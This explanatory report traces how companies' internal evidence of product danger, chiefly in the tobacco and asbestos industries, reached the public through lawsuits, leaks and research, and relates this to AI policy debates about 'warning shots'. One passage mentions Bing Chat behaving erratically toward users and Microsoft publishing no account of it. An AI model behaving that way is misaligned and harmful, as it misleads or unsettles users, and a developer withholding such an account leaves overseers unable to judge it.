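# How concealed industrial danger signs became public, and how long it took

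## What counts as a concealed danger sign and how the delay is measured

This report covers how outsiders find out that a company has seen evidence its product may seriously harm people, and how many years later they do. The company normally sees the evidence first, because its chemists run the animal tests, its doctors examine the workforce and its engineers read the failure reports. Historians, lawyers and economists have studied the question mostly through industrial cases, including tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline, PFAS chemicals, oil companies' climate research, a General Motors ignition switch and the Boeing 737 MAX. Writers on AI policy now cite some of the same history, because AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own systems.

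A danger sign is evidence, held inside an organisation, that its product or activity may cause serious harm. It need not be proof, and could be a rat study with a bad result or a run of odd complaints that an engineer has written up in a memo. Concealment means keeping a danger sign from the people at risk or from regulators. People use the word for four situations that have little in common except that the public was not informed. Only some cases involved a plot, though the word suggests one.

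The plainest form of concealment is hiding a finding, where a company has a result and someone with authority decides not to disclose it. Failing to report to a regulator is a narrower form. A statute sets the duty and often a deadline, so an outsider can prove a breach without proving bad intent. A company can break this duty while being fairly open with its own workers, or meet it without telling the people at risk anything.

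A company that pays for most of the research on a substance, or can veto its publication, may have no finding to hide, because the harm lies largely in studies that nobody ran. Sometimes the information is stuck in one department. A warranty clerk sees a pattern and the design engineer never hears of it, though nobody decided to withhold it. A law that forces companies to publish their findings would help expose a hidden rat study, but it would do very little about a pattern that no one in the company has put together.

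### Four dates, two delays

A hypothetical case shows why one measure of delay is not enough. A company starts selling a floor sealant in 1950. In 1955 its laboratory finds that the vapour damages rats' kidneys, and the head of research writes a memo about it. In 1961 a doctor notices that three floor layers in one town have kidney failure but cannot explain it. In 1968 a university team publishes a study linking the disease to the sealant, and the company replies that the science is uncertain. In 1994 a floor layer's widow sues. Her lawyers receive the memo in 1996, under a court order that forbids them to share it. In 1999 they present it at trial, and newspapers print it.

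| Date | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First internal danger sign | The earliest known document inside the company that records evidence of serious danger | 1955 |
| First visible harm | The first injury that outsiders could see, whether or not they knew the cause | 1961 |
| Hazard disclosure | The public could first learn that the danger existed | 1968 |
| Knowledge disclosure | The public could first learn that the company had known | 1999 |

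The delay to hazard disclosure is 13 years and the delay to knowledge disclosure is 44 years, and either is a fair answer to how long the secret lasted. The delay to knowledge disclosure can't be shorter than the delay to hazard disclosure, because anyone who learns that a company knew of a danger also learns of the danger. The delay to hazard disclosure can be negative if outside scientists publish before anyone in the company notices a problem.

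The two delays matter for different reasons. Hazard disclosure helps prevent harm, because after 1968 a careful floor layer could wear a mask or refuse the job. Knowledge disclosure affects blame and compensation, and also whether people believe the hazard is real. For 31 years a regulator had to weigh one university study against the denials of the firm that knew the product best, and the memo would have settled much of that dispute.

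All four dates are less certain than they look in a table. An older memo may turn up or may have been shredded, in which case the true delay is longer than the measured one. Hindsight can make the measured delay too long, because a memo that looks damning after forty years may have been one of hundreds of alarms that came to nothing. "Could first learn" is also a generous standard, since an article in a toxicology journal meets it even if no floor layer ever reads the article. Some harm is also latent, meaning the injury appears years after the exposure. The three men who fell ill in 1961 may have been harmed by what they breathed in 1951, before the company had any danger sign.

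### How a lawsuit brings documents out

In the invented case, the public can't read the memo until three years after the lawyers do. The delay comes from how American courts handle evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. Getting access to a company's files takes three steps.

U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a plaintiff begins a lawsuit with a complaint describing the injury and how the defendant caused it. A plaintiff who cannot show a connection to the matter and some harm from it lacks standing, as the U.S. Courts guide for journalists notes, and the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case. This may be the most important rule for timing, because someone generally has to suffer harm before a lawsuit can proceed, and a worried citizen cannot sue merely to find out whether a company has alarming files.

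Next, each side can demand documents from the other. Under the federal rules, reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), it may obtain anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the demand is proportionate to the case and the material is not legally privileged. The request must describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity", and the other side normally has 30 days to answer. Reagan (2012) writes in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide from the federal courts' research agency, that a party is presumptively entitled to the material information its opponent holds, provided it knows how to ask. Lawyers who don't know that a rat study exists may draft a request that misses it. If a company defies an order to hand over documents, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established, enter judgment against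 the company or hold it in contempt.

The last step is questioning under oath. Each side may send the other up to 25 written questions. It may also take depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness in front of a court reporter, ordinarily for no more than one seven-hour day. The plaintiff can name the company itself as the witness, which matters a great deal when information has stayed within one department. The company must then choose people to speak for it, and they must testify about whatever is "known or reasonably available to the organization." A manager testifying for the company therefore can't avoid questions about a laboratory memo by saying he never saw it.

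All of this can happen without the public learning anything. Reagan explains that parties used to file discovery material with the court, which made it part of the public record. Now they keep it themselves, and outsiders have no right to see it. Journalists have no right to attend depositions either. The plaintiff may ordinarily pass what she has learned to a newspaper, but not if a protective order forbids the parties to share what they obtained in discovery.

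The formal standard for such an order is strict. The company must show "good cause", meaning a specific and serious injury that disclosure would cause. Embarrassment is rarely enough for a business unless it would significantly hurt its competitive and financial position. Courts may also weigh public health and safety, according to U.S. Courts' *Caselaw study of discovery protective orders*. In large cases, though, judges often sign a blanket order, which lets the company mark its own documents confidential in good faith. The judge then looks at a document only if someone challenges the mark, and very few people have read the document and can do so.

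Getting around a court's confidentiality order is risky. Reagan describes a suit against a drug manufacturer in which an expert witness who wanted to spread confidential documents encouraged a lawyer to subpoena them in a barely related case. The lawyer then gave them to the press. A federal appeals court upheld an order barring further distribution and requiring the documents' return.

Sealing is different from a protective order, though people often confuse the two. When a party files a document with the court, for instance to support a motion, it becomes part of a record that the public can normally read. Sealing keeps it out of public view. Reagan (2010), in *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings*, describes court records as presumptively public and says that secrecy requires compelling reasons and is often only temporary. A protective order therefore does not by itself justify sealing.

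In 2020 the law professor Eugene Volokh and a press-freedom group asked the federal judiciary for a new rule on sealing. Among other things, it would have required court clerks to unseal documents six months after a final decision. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025) reports that it dropped the subject that October. It did not want uniform national procedures, and it thought judges already understood that sealing requires a stronger justification. Whether judges act on that understanding is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the wording of the rules.

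Most documents never reach that test. The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, according to the journalists' guide, and a settlement can keep the evidence from the public. If the widow had accepted a payment in 1997, the memo would have stayed out of public view, and the fourth row of the table might still be blank.

### The other routes out

Discovery is one of five routes by which a danger sign reaches the public. Another is a leak by a whistleblower, an insider who passes evidence to an authority, a journalist or the public. A leak doesn't require an injured plaintiff, so in principle it can come before any harm, but it does require someone willing to take the risk. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, assembled cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries to advise governments on AI. They concluded that whistleblower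 programmes work better when they pay and protect informants, allow anonymous reports, advise people who are still deciding whether to come forward, and have enough staff and money. The recommendations are sensible, but the dataset includes only people who came forward, so it cannot show how many others saw something similar and kept quiet.

Journalists sometimes uncover documents themselves and sometimes bring findings from another route to a larger audience, so it can be hard to say which route deserves credit for a disclosure. Independent scientists need access only to the substance, the patients or the atmosphere, not to the company's files. Their findings lead to hazard disclosure but not to knowledge disclosure, which is why the two are 31 years apart in the invented case.

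Official inquiries by legislatures, safety agencies or prosecutors can compel documents, as a court can. They can sometimes obtain documents covered by a protective order. Reagan notes that in several federal circuits a grand jury's subpoena automatically overrides such an order. But official inquiries usually start only after a disaster or a newspaper story.

### Warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event or finding that reveals a serious danger before a catastrophe happens. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more worried about the next one. It calls milder events "warning signs". The wider sense is the relevant one for comparisons with industrial history, because a danger sign inside an AI company can serve as a warning shot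 only if people outside the company learn of it.

Older industrial cases help in estimating how soon a concealed danger sign would become public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, uses tobacco and oil to argue for transparency rules, outside assessment and whistleblower protection before harm occurs. It notes that litigation eventually exposed the evidence on tobacco, but only after decades of damage to public health. It also cautions that AI companies may not share those industries' motives, and notes that many have published safety frameworks. Both cases concern withheld findings and distorted science. A laboratory where one team's worrying result never reaches the people who decide on a release would need a different precedent.

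Others expect the warning to come from events. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI systems are strong in some areas and weak in others, so one might overrate its abilities and fail visibly before it could do anything decisive. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to predict whether such events will happen and doubts that humanity is ready to make full use of them. Whether this is reassuring or alarming depends on how long the evidence takes to become public. If a danger takes five years to mature and the evidence takes thirteen to come out, the warning arrives eight years late.

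A harder objection is that identifying a warning sign requires interpretation. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who prefers to can call the event a minor bug. Gwern was reacting to Bing Chat, the assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes behaved erratically in front of its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* criticizes Microsoft for never publishing a report on the incident, so the public saw the behaviour but not the company's own account of it. In the 1968 floor sealant case, too, people had seen the problem but lacked the document that might have told them how seriously to take it.

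Several kinds of evidence help estimate how long such documents stay hidden. Case histories can fix dates to the year and show how a secret became public, but they cover only secrets that came out. Large samples show which routes to disclosure matter most often, but give less detail about each one. Estimates of undetected misconduct cover the secrets that both of these miss, though they have to rely on indirect inference. Mathematical models calculate a secret's expected lifetime from assumptions about how many people share it and how readily each of them talks, so the results are only as good as those assumptions. Recent AI incidents are closest to the subject, but the industry is too young for delays of twenty years to appear in the data.

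## Tobacco: a leaked box, then millions of pages from lawsuits

Courts eventually made the American cigarette companies publish their own files, so historians can follow this case almost memo by memo. By 1964 anyone could read in a government report that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but it took another thirty years, until 1994, for the public to get a good look at what the companies had privately believed.

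### What the companies wrote and what they told smokers

The first evidence came from outside the tobacco companies. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies showing that lung cancer patients smoked more than comparable patients without the disease. In 1953 Wynder and Graham reported that cigarette tar produced tumours on the skin of mice.

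That same year Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the cancer literature for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes his survey and many later documents. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton represented the state of Minnesota against the tobacco companies, so they chose the most damaging documents, but they give each one's file number so that anyone can check the original.

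In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the American tobacco industry to find out how many people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met accepted this except one man, who did not work for a tobacco company. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds scientist, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

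Much of this came from other people's research. An outsider with access to a medical library could have written Teague's survey, but could not have known that people inside Reynolds found the published studies convincing. The companies also had their own results. In 1965 a scientist at Brown & Williamson, BAT's American sister firm, reported that smoke was "weakly carcinogenic" in animal tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994).

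Tobacco companies recognised that nicotine was addictive before the outside world did. In a 1961 document quoted in the WHO's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002), a senior BAT scientist wrote, "Smokers are nicotine addicts." In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a memo that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". He also proposed acknowledging a possible link with cancer so that the industry could work openly on removing whatever caused it. The industry did not take his advice. Six months after the memo, the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, published the report that blamed smoking for lung cancer. It classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General's report reversed that judgement until 1988.

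The companies told smokers something different. In January 1954 the manufacturers published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*. The companies said they did not believe their products were harmful and promised to pay for impartial research through a new committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1972 an internal memo at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Reynolds was still advertising an "open controversy" over lung cancer in 1983. On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven companies testified before a House subcommittee that nicotine is not addictive, according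 to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998).

### Why the early lawsuits opened so few files

The first smoker sued a tobacco company in 1954. The companies handed over virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). Yet plaintiffs had a legal procedure for demanding documents throughout those years.

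Part of the explanation is that an early plaintiff had to prove that cigarettes had caused the cancer and that the manufacturer could have foreseen it, and the best evidence on both points was in the manufacturer's files. In the Lartigue case, tried in 1960, the jury found for the companies. The appeals court agreed, holding that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable". At the time of the trial, Reynolds, one of the defendants, had owned Teague's survey for seven years. In 1970 an outside lawyer warned Brown & Williamson that proof of what a company actually knew would be devastating in front of a judge and jury.

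The cost of litigation explains much of the remaining delay. The companies resisted every request until a judge ruled on it, and questioned plaintiffs and minor witnesses for days. Paraphrasing General Patton, a Reynolds lawyer wrote in 1988 that the company had won by making its opponents spend all of their money. Confidentiality orders raised plaintiffs' costs further, because a lawyer who had paid to obtain a document could not pass it to the next plaintiff.

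The companies tried to keep their papers secret in the first case to yield many documents. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for almost forty years, and her husband Antonio sued three manufacturers in New Jersey in August 1983. According to the Third Circuit's 1986 appeal ruling on the secrecy dispute, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the companies had already handed over a great many documents when they asked for a blanket protective order in March 1985. The order would have kept the papers from the public and from lawyers in similar suits. The plaintiffs objected that the real aim was to make future suits too expensive. A magistrate sided with the companies, but the trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, loosened the order so far that most of the papers could have gone to the press. The Third Circuit held that he had misread the law and told him to reconsider. When the companies challenged his next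 order, with over 100 similar suits by then pending elsewhere, the Third Circuit turned them down.

The 1980s suits produced about 1.7 million pages, by Walburn's count, and the Cipollone trial of 1988 put some of them before the public. But Brown & Williamson had produced only 1,350 pages in all its litigation before 1994, and BAT in England had produced none.

In a companion suit, Sarokin went further, concluding that the companies had probably used their lawyers to conceal a fraud and calling the industry a possible "king of concealment and disinformation". The appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds in 1992 and took him off the case. The next year, after ten years of tobacco litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because it could no longer afford it. In 1992 the legal scholar Robert Rabin had judged it unlikely that new lawsuits would turn up egregious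 evidence of a cover-up.

### The paralegal and the box

Merrell Williams had a doctorate in theatre, a few paralegal classes and almost no money when a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired him in 1988. The firm represented Brown & Williamson and paid him $9 an hour to sort boxes of company records and mark the sensitive ones. It needed people to do this because smokers were suing, so lawsuits that had failed to open the files created the job that let him leak them. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013) describes how he carried papers out in the lining of his overcoat and under an old weight-loss corset. He continued until the firm laid him off in 1992.

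Williams failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor in the stolen papers. In 1993, after Williams had heart surgery that he blamed on smoking and job stress, his lawyer offered to return the documents and pressed for a settlement of his health claim. The law firm and Brown & Williamson instead obtained a court order that required him to return the papers and forbade him to discuss them, even with his own lawyer. He returned two boxes of documents.

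Copies of the documents survived, and Williams went to Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had made a fortune suing asbestos companies. Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew them to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had just heard the seven executives. Newspapers began printing the documents in early May 1994, six years after Williams took the job.

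Brown & Williamson called him a thief, and former colleagues swore that he was a "conniving opportunist". He had signed two confidentiality agreements, and Scruggs later bought him a house and a boat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. This matters when weighing whistleblowers' motives, but it has no bearing on whether the papers were real, which the company confirmed when it demanded them back.

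On 12 May 1994 a box with about 4,000 pages of the documents reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The sender gave his name as "Mr. Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. According to Weiner (1996), in *The cigarette papers*, Glantz put the box in the university library because his office was tiny. The library could admit only one reader at a time, so a librarian proposed scanning the pages and later putting them on the web. Both decisions helped to win a lawsuit, although neither Glantz nor the librarian was thinking about one at the time.

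In January 1995, Brown & Williamson learned where the papers were. It sent investigators to watch the reading room, then sued for the return of its property. But the company still had its originals, so its real aim was to stop people from reading the papers, and American courts very rarely block publication in advance. The California Supreme Court turned the company down on 29 June 1995, and within a day the library had begun posting the papers. A Virginia judge had already refused to let the company subpoena documents from *USA Today*, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge quashes tobacco company subpoena* (1994).

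More than two dozen book publishers rejected Glantz's analysis of the documents, several because they feared being sued. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) sent his group's five articles to eight reviewers instead of the usual three and printed all five on 19 July 1995. The lead article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), concluded that Brown & Williamson and BAT had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoke was carcinogenic. Part of the argument is that lawyers had steered company scientists away from certain studies, and that a company that sincerely doubted the danger would have had no reason to fear the results. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a company facing lawsuits might fear even a misleading result. Yeaman's memo is stronger evidence because he wrote down what he thought.

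### How lawyers came to hold the science

Another of the JAMA articles, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), found that scientific merit played little role in choosing which outside projects to fund. The lawyers' control of research explains much of why exposure took so long. American law protects confidential communications between client and lawyer, and usually also material a lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. It does not protect a laboratory report merely because someone has sent a copy to the legal department, but the tobacco companies acted for decades as if it did.

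Rodgman finished a report called "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies" in 1955, and it stayed in the lawyers' files for more than forty years. When Reynolds had to list the papers it was withholding, it described the report as work done for the legal department to help lawyers give advice, though nothing on the title page indicated a legal purpose.

The Council for Tobacco Research had a similar arrangement for outside work. According to a document from Liggett, one of the manufacturers, the council's scientific director reviewed each proposed "special project". If he liked it, the council sponsored it; otherwise it became a "lawyers' special project", and the industry claimed that the results were privileged. In 1978 a senior figure at the council suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

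Lawyers and managers also prevented evidence from being created. In the mid-1960s a Reynolds scientist studying nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens in smoke, was told to leave his findings in his laboratory notebook and not write a final report. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble's research on nicotine ended when the company dismissed him in the spring of 1984, so no court could later demand the studies he would have done. According to an internal account, the cause was an unfavourable review by the company's outside lawyers. But the letter that accompanied the review dates from July, after the dismissal, so it does not establish who made the decision.

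### Minnesota gets the indexes, then the withheld papers

In August 1994 Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The industry could not blame these plaintiffs for choosing to smoke, as it could Rose Cipollone, and a state could fund a long lawsuit more easily than a small law firm could.

Many lawyers thought the Williams papers had made further discovery unnecessary, and the companies offered Minnesota only what they had already produced elsewhere. The state refused the offer and over the next four years obtained about 35 million pages, including more than four million from Brown & Williamson.

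When Minnesota described the documents it wanted, the companies' lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The state instead sought the indexes that company lawyers had made of the files after the Cipollone case to prepare for future suits. Reynolds alone put the cost of its indexing at $90 million. Minnesota needed sixteen months and eight court orders to get the indexes, which the companies handed over only after the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. The plaintiffs could then ask for particular documents.

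Some files were abroad. In a handwritten note, Thomas Osdene, a former research director at Philip Morris, gave instructions to ship documents to Cologne, where the company used a laboratory. He also wanted important letters sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked about the note, he invoked his right against self-incrimination. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered Philip Morris to search its foreign affiliates. American Tobacco never fully obeyed his orders, so he told the jurors they could assume that its missing research was unfavourable.

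The companies still claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. Minnesota relied on an exception to privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. At this stage, a plaintiff only has to show enough evidence to make the fraud plausible, and Fitzpatrick ruled in May 1997 that the state had done so. He calculated that one lawyer spending five minutes on each disputed document would need more than six years, so he sorted the documents into categories and had a court-appointed lawyer, called a special master, read samples from each. The companies argued that this denied them due process, but Minnesota's Supreme Court thought that reviewing every document line by line was impossible.

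On 6 April 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the companies gave up about 39,000 of the withheld documents. In one memo a Reynolds official discussed "invalidating" research reports and removing them from the files. Ciresi and colleagues present the memo as part of a systematic effort to cleanse the record. But the Minnesota Daily's trial report, *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*, notes that Reynolds invalidated about 15 reports a year for various reasons, including errors, and that nothing in court that day suggested anyone had removed reports from the files.

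The plaintiffs had most of the pages long before the public did. Fitzpatrick had originally kept the collection closed except for documents introduced as evidence. He opened some 33 million pages in late March 1998 at the companies' request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998). The state's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had earlier dismissed the request as a public relations ploy.

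The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it would have gone to the jury. Unlike many settlements, this one kept the evidence public, because the state insisted that the document warehouses in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, stay open. Minnesota had used only about 2,000 documents at trial. Later that year 46 other states signed the $206 billion Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the companies to post their litigation documents online.

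The companies settled without a court finding against them, but in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a federal racketeering suit that they had conspired to mislead the public about the dangers of smoking. MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006) reports that she also ordered them to keep supplying documents to the Minnesota warehouse. Her ruling shows that the concealment was deliberate, and it carries weight as evidence because she had heard the companies' side, whereas Minnesota's lawyers had picked out the most useful one or two per cent of the pages delivered to Minneapolis.

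### The defence that everybody knew

By the 1980s the companies had begun to argue that American packets had carried a health warning since 1966, so the risks were common knowledge and anyone who smoked had accepted them. The argument has some force, because the hazard was public and the secret reports of the 1950s mostly restated published science. Even Ciresi and colleagues concede that Rodgman's early reports look fairly innocuous today.

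But the companies were telling smokers that nobody had proved the danger. In the Minnesota trial, Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified that everybody in the world believed smoking caused disease. When asked whether he believed it himself, he said he didn't know. People can be aware of a claim and still doubt it, particularly if the companies that know the product best keep disputing it.

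The argument is much weaker for addiction. Someone at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1978 that "very few consumers are aware of the effects of nicotine," which is close to the opposite of common knowledge. In 1980 a Tobacco Institute employee noted that the industry could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Rose Cipollone had also started smoking long before the warnings, and probably before the studies of 1950, so she was already a smoker when the risk became common knowledge.

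### The two delays

Cancer and addiction need separate calculations, because the companies learned about one largely from outsiders and understood the other before the health authorities did.

| | Lung cancer | Nicotine addiction |
|---|---|---|
| First internal danger sign | 1953, Teague's survey | 1961, BAT scientist's remark |
| Hazard disclosure | 1950, published studies | 1988 at the latest, Surgeon General's report |
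| Knowledge disclosure | 1994, Williams papers | 1994, Williams papers |
| Delay to hazard disclosure | minus 3 years | up to 27 years |
| Delay to knowledge disclosure | 41 years | 33 years |

The delay to hazard disclosure for lung cancer is 11 years if the public could not reasonably have been expected to know about the disease until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The 27 years for addiction is an upper limit, since individual researchers had argued well before 1988 that nicotine was addictive.

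The date of disclosure is also open to dispute. If the papers in the Cipollone trial count as disclosure, the delay for cancer falls to 35 years. Another set of papers came from John Hill, whose public relations firm had planned the Frank Statement campaign. He gave his files to a historical society in Wisconsin soon after the 1964 report, and the archive kept them sealed until 1989. Cummings and Pollay suspect that Hill had moral qualms and wanted people to find the files. The best single date is still 1994, because the evidence on both cancer and nicotine reached a wide audience that year.

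### What the archive holds now

UCSF built a permanent archive in 2002, starting with about 40 million pages the companies had given the state attorneys general. The 2006 ruling required the companies to publish new litigation documents until 2021, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The tobacco collection passed 100 million pages in July 2024, according to *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million* (Glantz, 2024). *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library* (Glantz) gives a later count of 103.2 million pages in 17.7 million documents.

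Much of the recent growth comes from Juul Labs, whose e-cigarette went on sale in 2015. That count included 2.7 million Juul documents, and the number had reached 4.9 million by early 2026, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public, bringing total to 4.9 million*. If the library has removed nothing since that count, the whole tobacco collection now holds close to 20 million documents. Juul's emails and memos became public within about a decade of the product's launch because the states that sued the company required it to release them as part of their settlements.

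## Asbestos: the Sumner Simpson papers

Richard Scruggs, the lawyer who helped get the Brown & Williamson papers to Congress, had made his money suing asbestos companies. Those suits also involved a famous set of papers, the correspondence of Sumner Simpson, who was president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan from the 1930s until his death in the 1950s. Simpson kept the papers in the company vault, and the public first heard of them in 1978, more than forty years after he wrote the letter that people now quote most.

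Asbestos is a mineral that splits into fine fibres and resists heat, so manufacturers wove it into cloth, lined brakes with it and sold it to insulate pipes and ships. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the disease generally appears ten to twenty-five years or more after the first exposure, and the scarring can continue after exposure ends. The fibres can also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, which takes about as long to appear.

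This latency misled even people who looked for the harm. In 1945 researchers published a survey of insulation workers in eastern Navy shipyards. They found three cases of asbestosis and called the work "a relatively safe operation", but 95 per cent of the men had been doing it for less than ten years. The researchers added that more of the men would have become ill if they had worked steadily in heavy dust.

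### What the box held

The Third Circuit's *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc.* (1991) describes about 6,000 papers, mostly letters among Simpson, Vandiver Brown and others. Brown was the in-house lawyer for Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer.

In September 1935 A.S. Rossiter of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson whether he would object to an article on his company's dust control. Rossiter reminded him that the magazine had raised the subject of asbestosis several times and that Simpson had always asked it to print nothing, "for certain obvious reasons". Simpson forwarded the letter to Brown, commenting, "I think the less said about asbestosis, the better off we are." Brown agreed and added that if they ever allowed an article, the editors should use American data, because the disease looked milder in American cases than in English ones.

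Newspapers usually print Simpson's sentence with "asbestos" in place of "asbestosis". The court's version is more damaging, since it has him naming the disease.

One federal judge thought Simpson might only have meant that the industry should keep quiet about the British findings until it had finished its own survey, and Simpson did write that they would do as well to say nothing until then. But this reading does not explain why he had "always" made the same request, or why Brown replied as though they might never permit an article.

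Other letters concern research the industry paid for. In *New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers*, published in the Washington Post, Richards (1978) described a study by Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, which insured much of the industry against workers' claims. In 1934, while New Jersey was considering whether to compensate workers for asbestosis, Lanza showed his draft to Brown and another industry lawyer. Brown assured him that nobody wanted him to change "any scientific facts or inevitable conclusions". He asked only that Lanza include everything favourable and make nothing unfavourable look worse than it was. Lanza lowered his estimate of the damage, and New Jersey did not add asbestosis to its list of compensable diseases for another eleven years. The state might have waited anyway, but the lawyers plainly hoped the wording would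 matter.

In 1936 Simpson proposed that six firms pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. He wrote that the firms could decide "from time to time" whether to publish anything, and he favoured telling doctors about the results if they were "of the right type". The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, agreed to publish only with the sponsors' permission, and little of the work had appeared when he died in 1946. Harriet Hardy, a retired Harvard professor of medicine, recalled visiting him shortly before his death. She said he showed her cats with scarred lungs and was upset that Johns-Manville would not let him publish. Hardy gave this account three decades after the visit, but it is consistent with the contract.

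Brown was still handling the results two years later. In a letter marked confidential, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), another manufacturer, the Keasbey & Mattison Company, thanked him for copies of the laboratory's report and his comments on it.

### Claims and medical examinations

Lawyers also found evidence outside Simpson's box that the company knew about the disease. *Early Compensation Claims Filed Against Raybestos-Manhattan/Raymark*, a trial exhibit, lists twenty claims by the company's workers between 1933 and 1939, nineteen of them for asbestosis. So at least one of Simpson's employees had already filed a claim for asbestosis when he wrote his letter.

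Several other firms had paid or faced such claims before 1964, when the major manufacturers said they first learned of the danger. A lawyer for Johns-Manville objected that many of the medical files were incomplete and that some of the claims might not prove anything. This is a fair objection to individual claims, but even with incomplete files, managers could see that workers kept making them.

The worst evidence concerned Johns-Manville's medical examinations of its workers. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, then head of the medical department at the company's Canadian operation, noted that some workers had asbestosis and did not know it. He reported the company's view that a man who was not yet disabled should not be told, so that he could "live and work in peace" and the company could benefit from his experience. Another Johns-Manville official, Wilbur Ruff, swore in 1978 that the company had kept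 this policy until 1971. Both officials described a deliberate policy, though Johns-Manville and Raybestos denied suppressing information about asbestos more generally.

Smith also testified that he had warned executives in 1952 about the danger to insulation workers, who used the company's products but mostly worked for other employers. He said medical staff proposed warning labels around that time. The company began using them in 1964. At Philip Carey, another manufacturer, an outside doctor hired in 1963 recommended labels and predicted lawsuits if the company didn't use them, and the company ended his contract.

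### How Motley found the papers

The first suits did not depend on the Sumner Simpson papers. Ward Stephenson, a Texas lawyer, represented an insulation worker named Tomplait in a workers' compensation claim. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the insurers settled for $7,500 after Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, examined Tomplait's X-rays in 1965 and diagnosed asbestosis. Stephenson then sued eleven companies for $500,000 on Tomplait's behalf. He later represented Clarence Borel, who had worked with asbestos insulation since 1936.

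Borel sued in October 1969 and died before the trial. The jury set the damages at $79,436, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1973. It held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with the science and test its own products. Borel's widow did not need the companies' private letters to show what they knew, because the court presumed that they knew what was in the medical journals.

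The ruling encouraged many more people to sue. The number of suits grew from a handful in about 1973, by Richards' count, to more than 1,000 by November 1978. But a company still had to warn only of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen, and a jury could decide that it had not foreseen them. The companies' lawyers told juries that they had learned of the danger only recently, and this defense often worked. Ron Motley, a lawyer in South Carolina, lost his first asbestos trial in November 1977 and another in April 1978.

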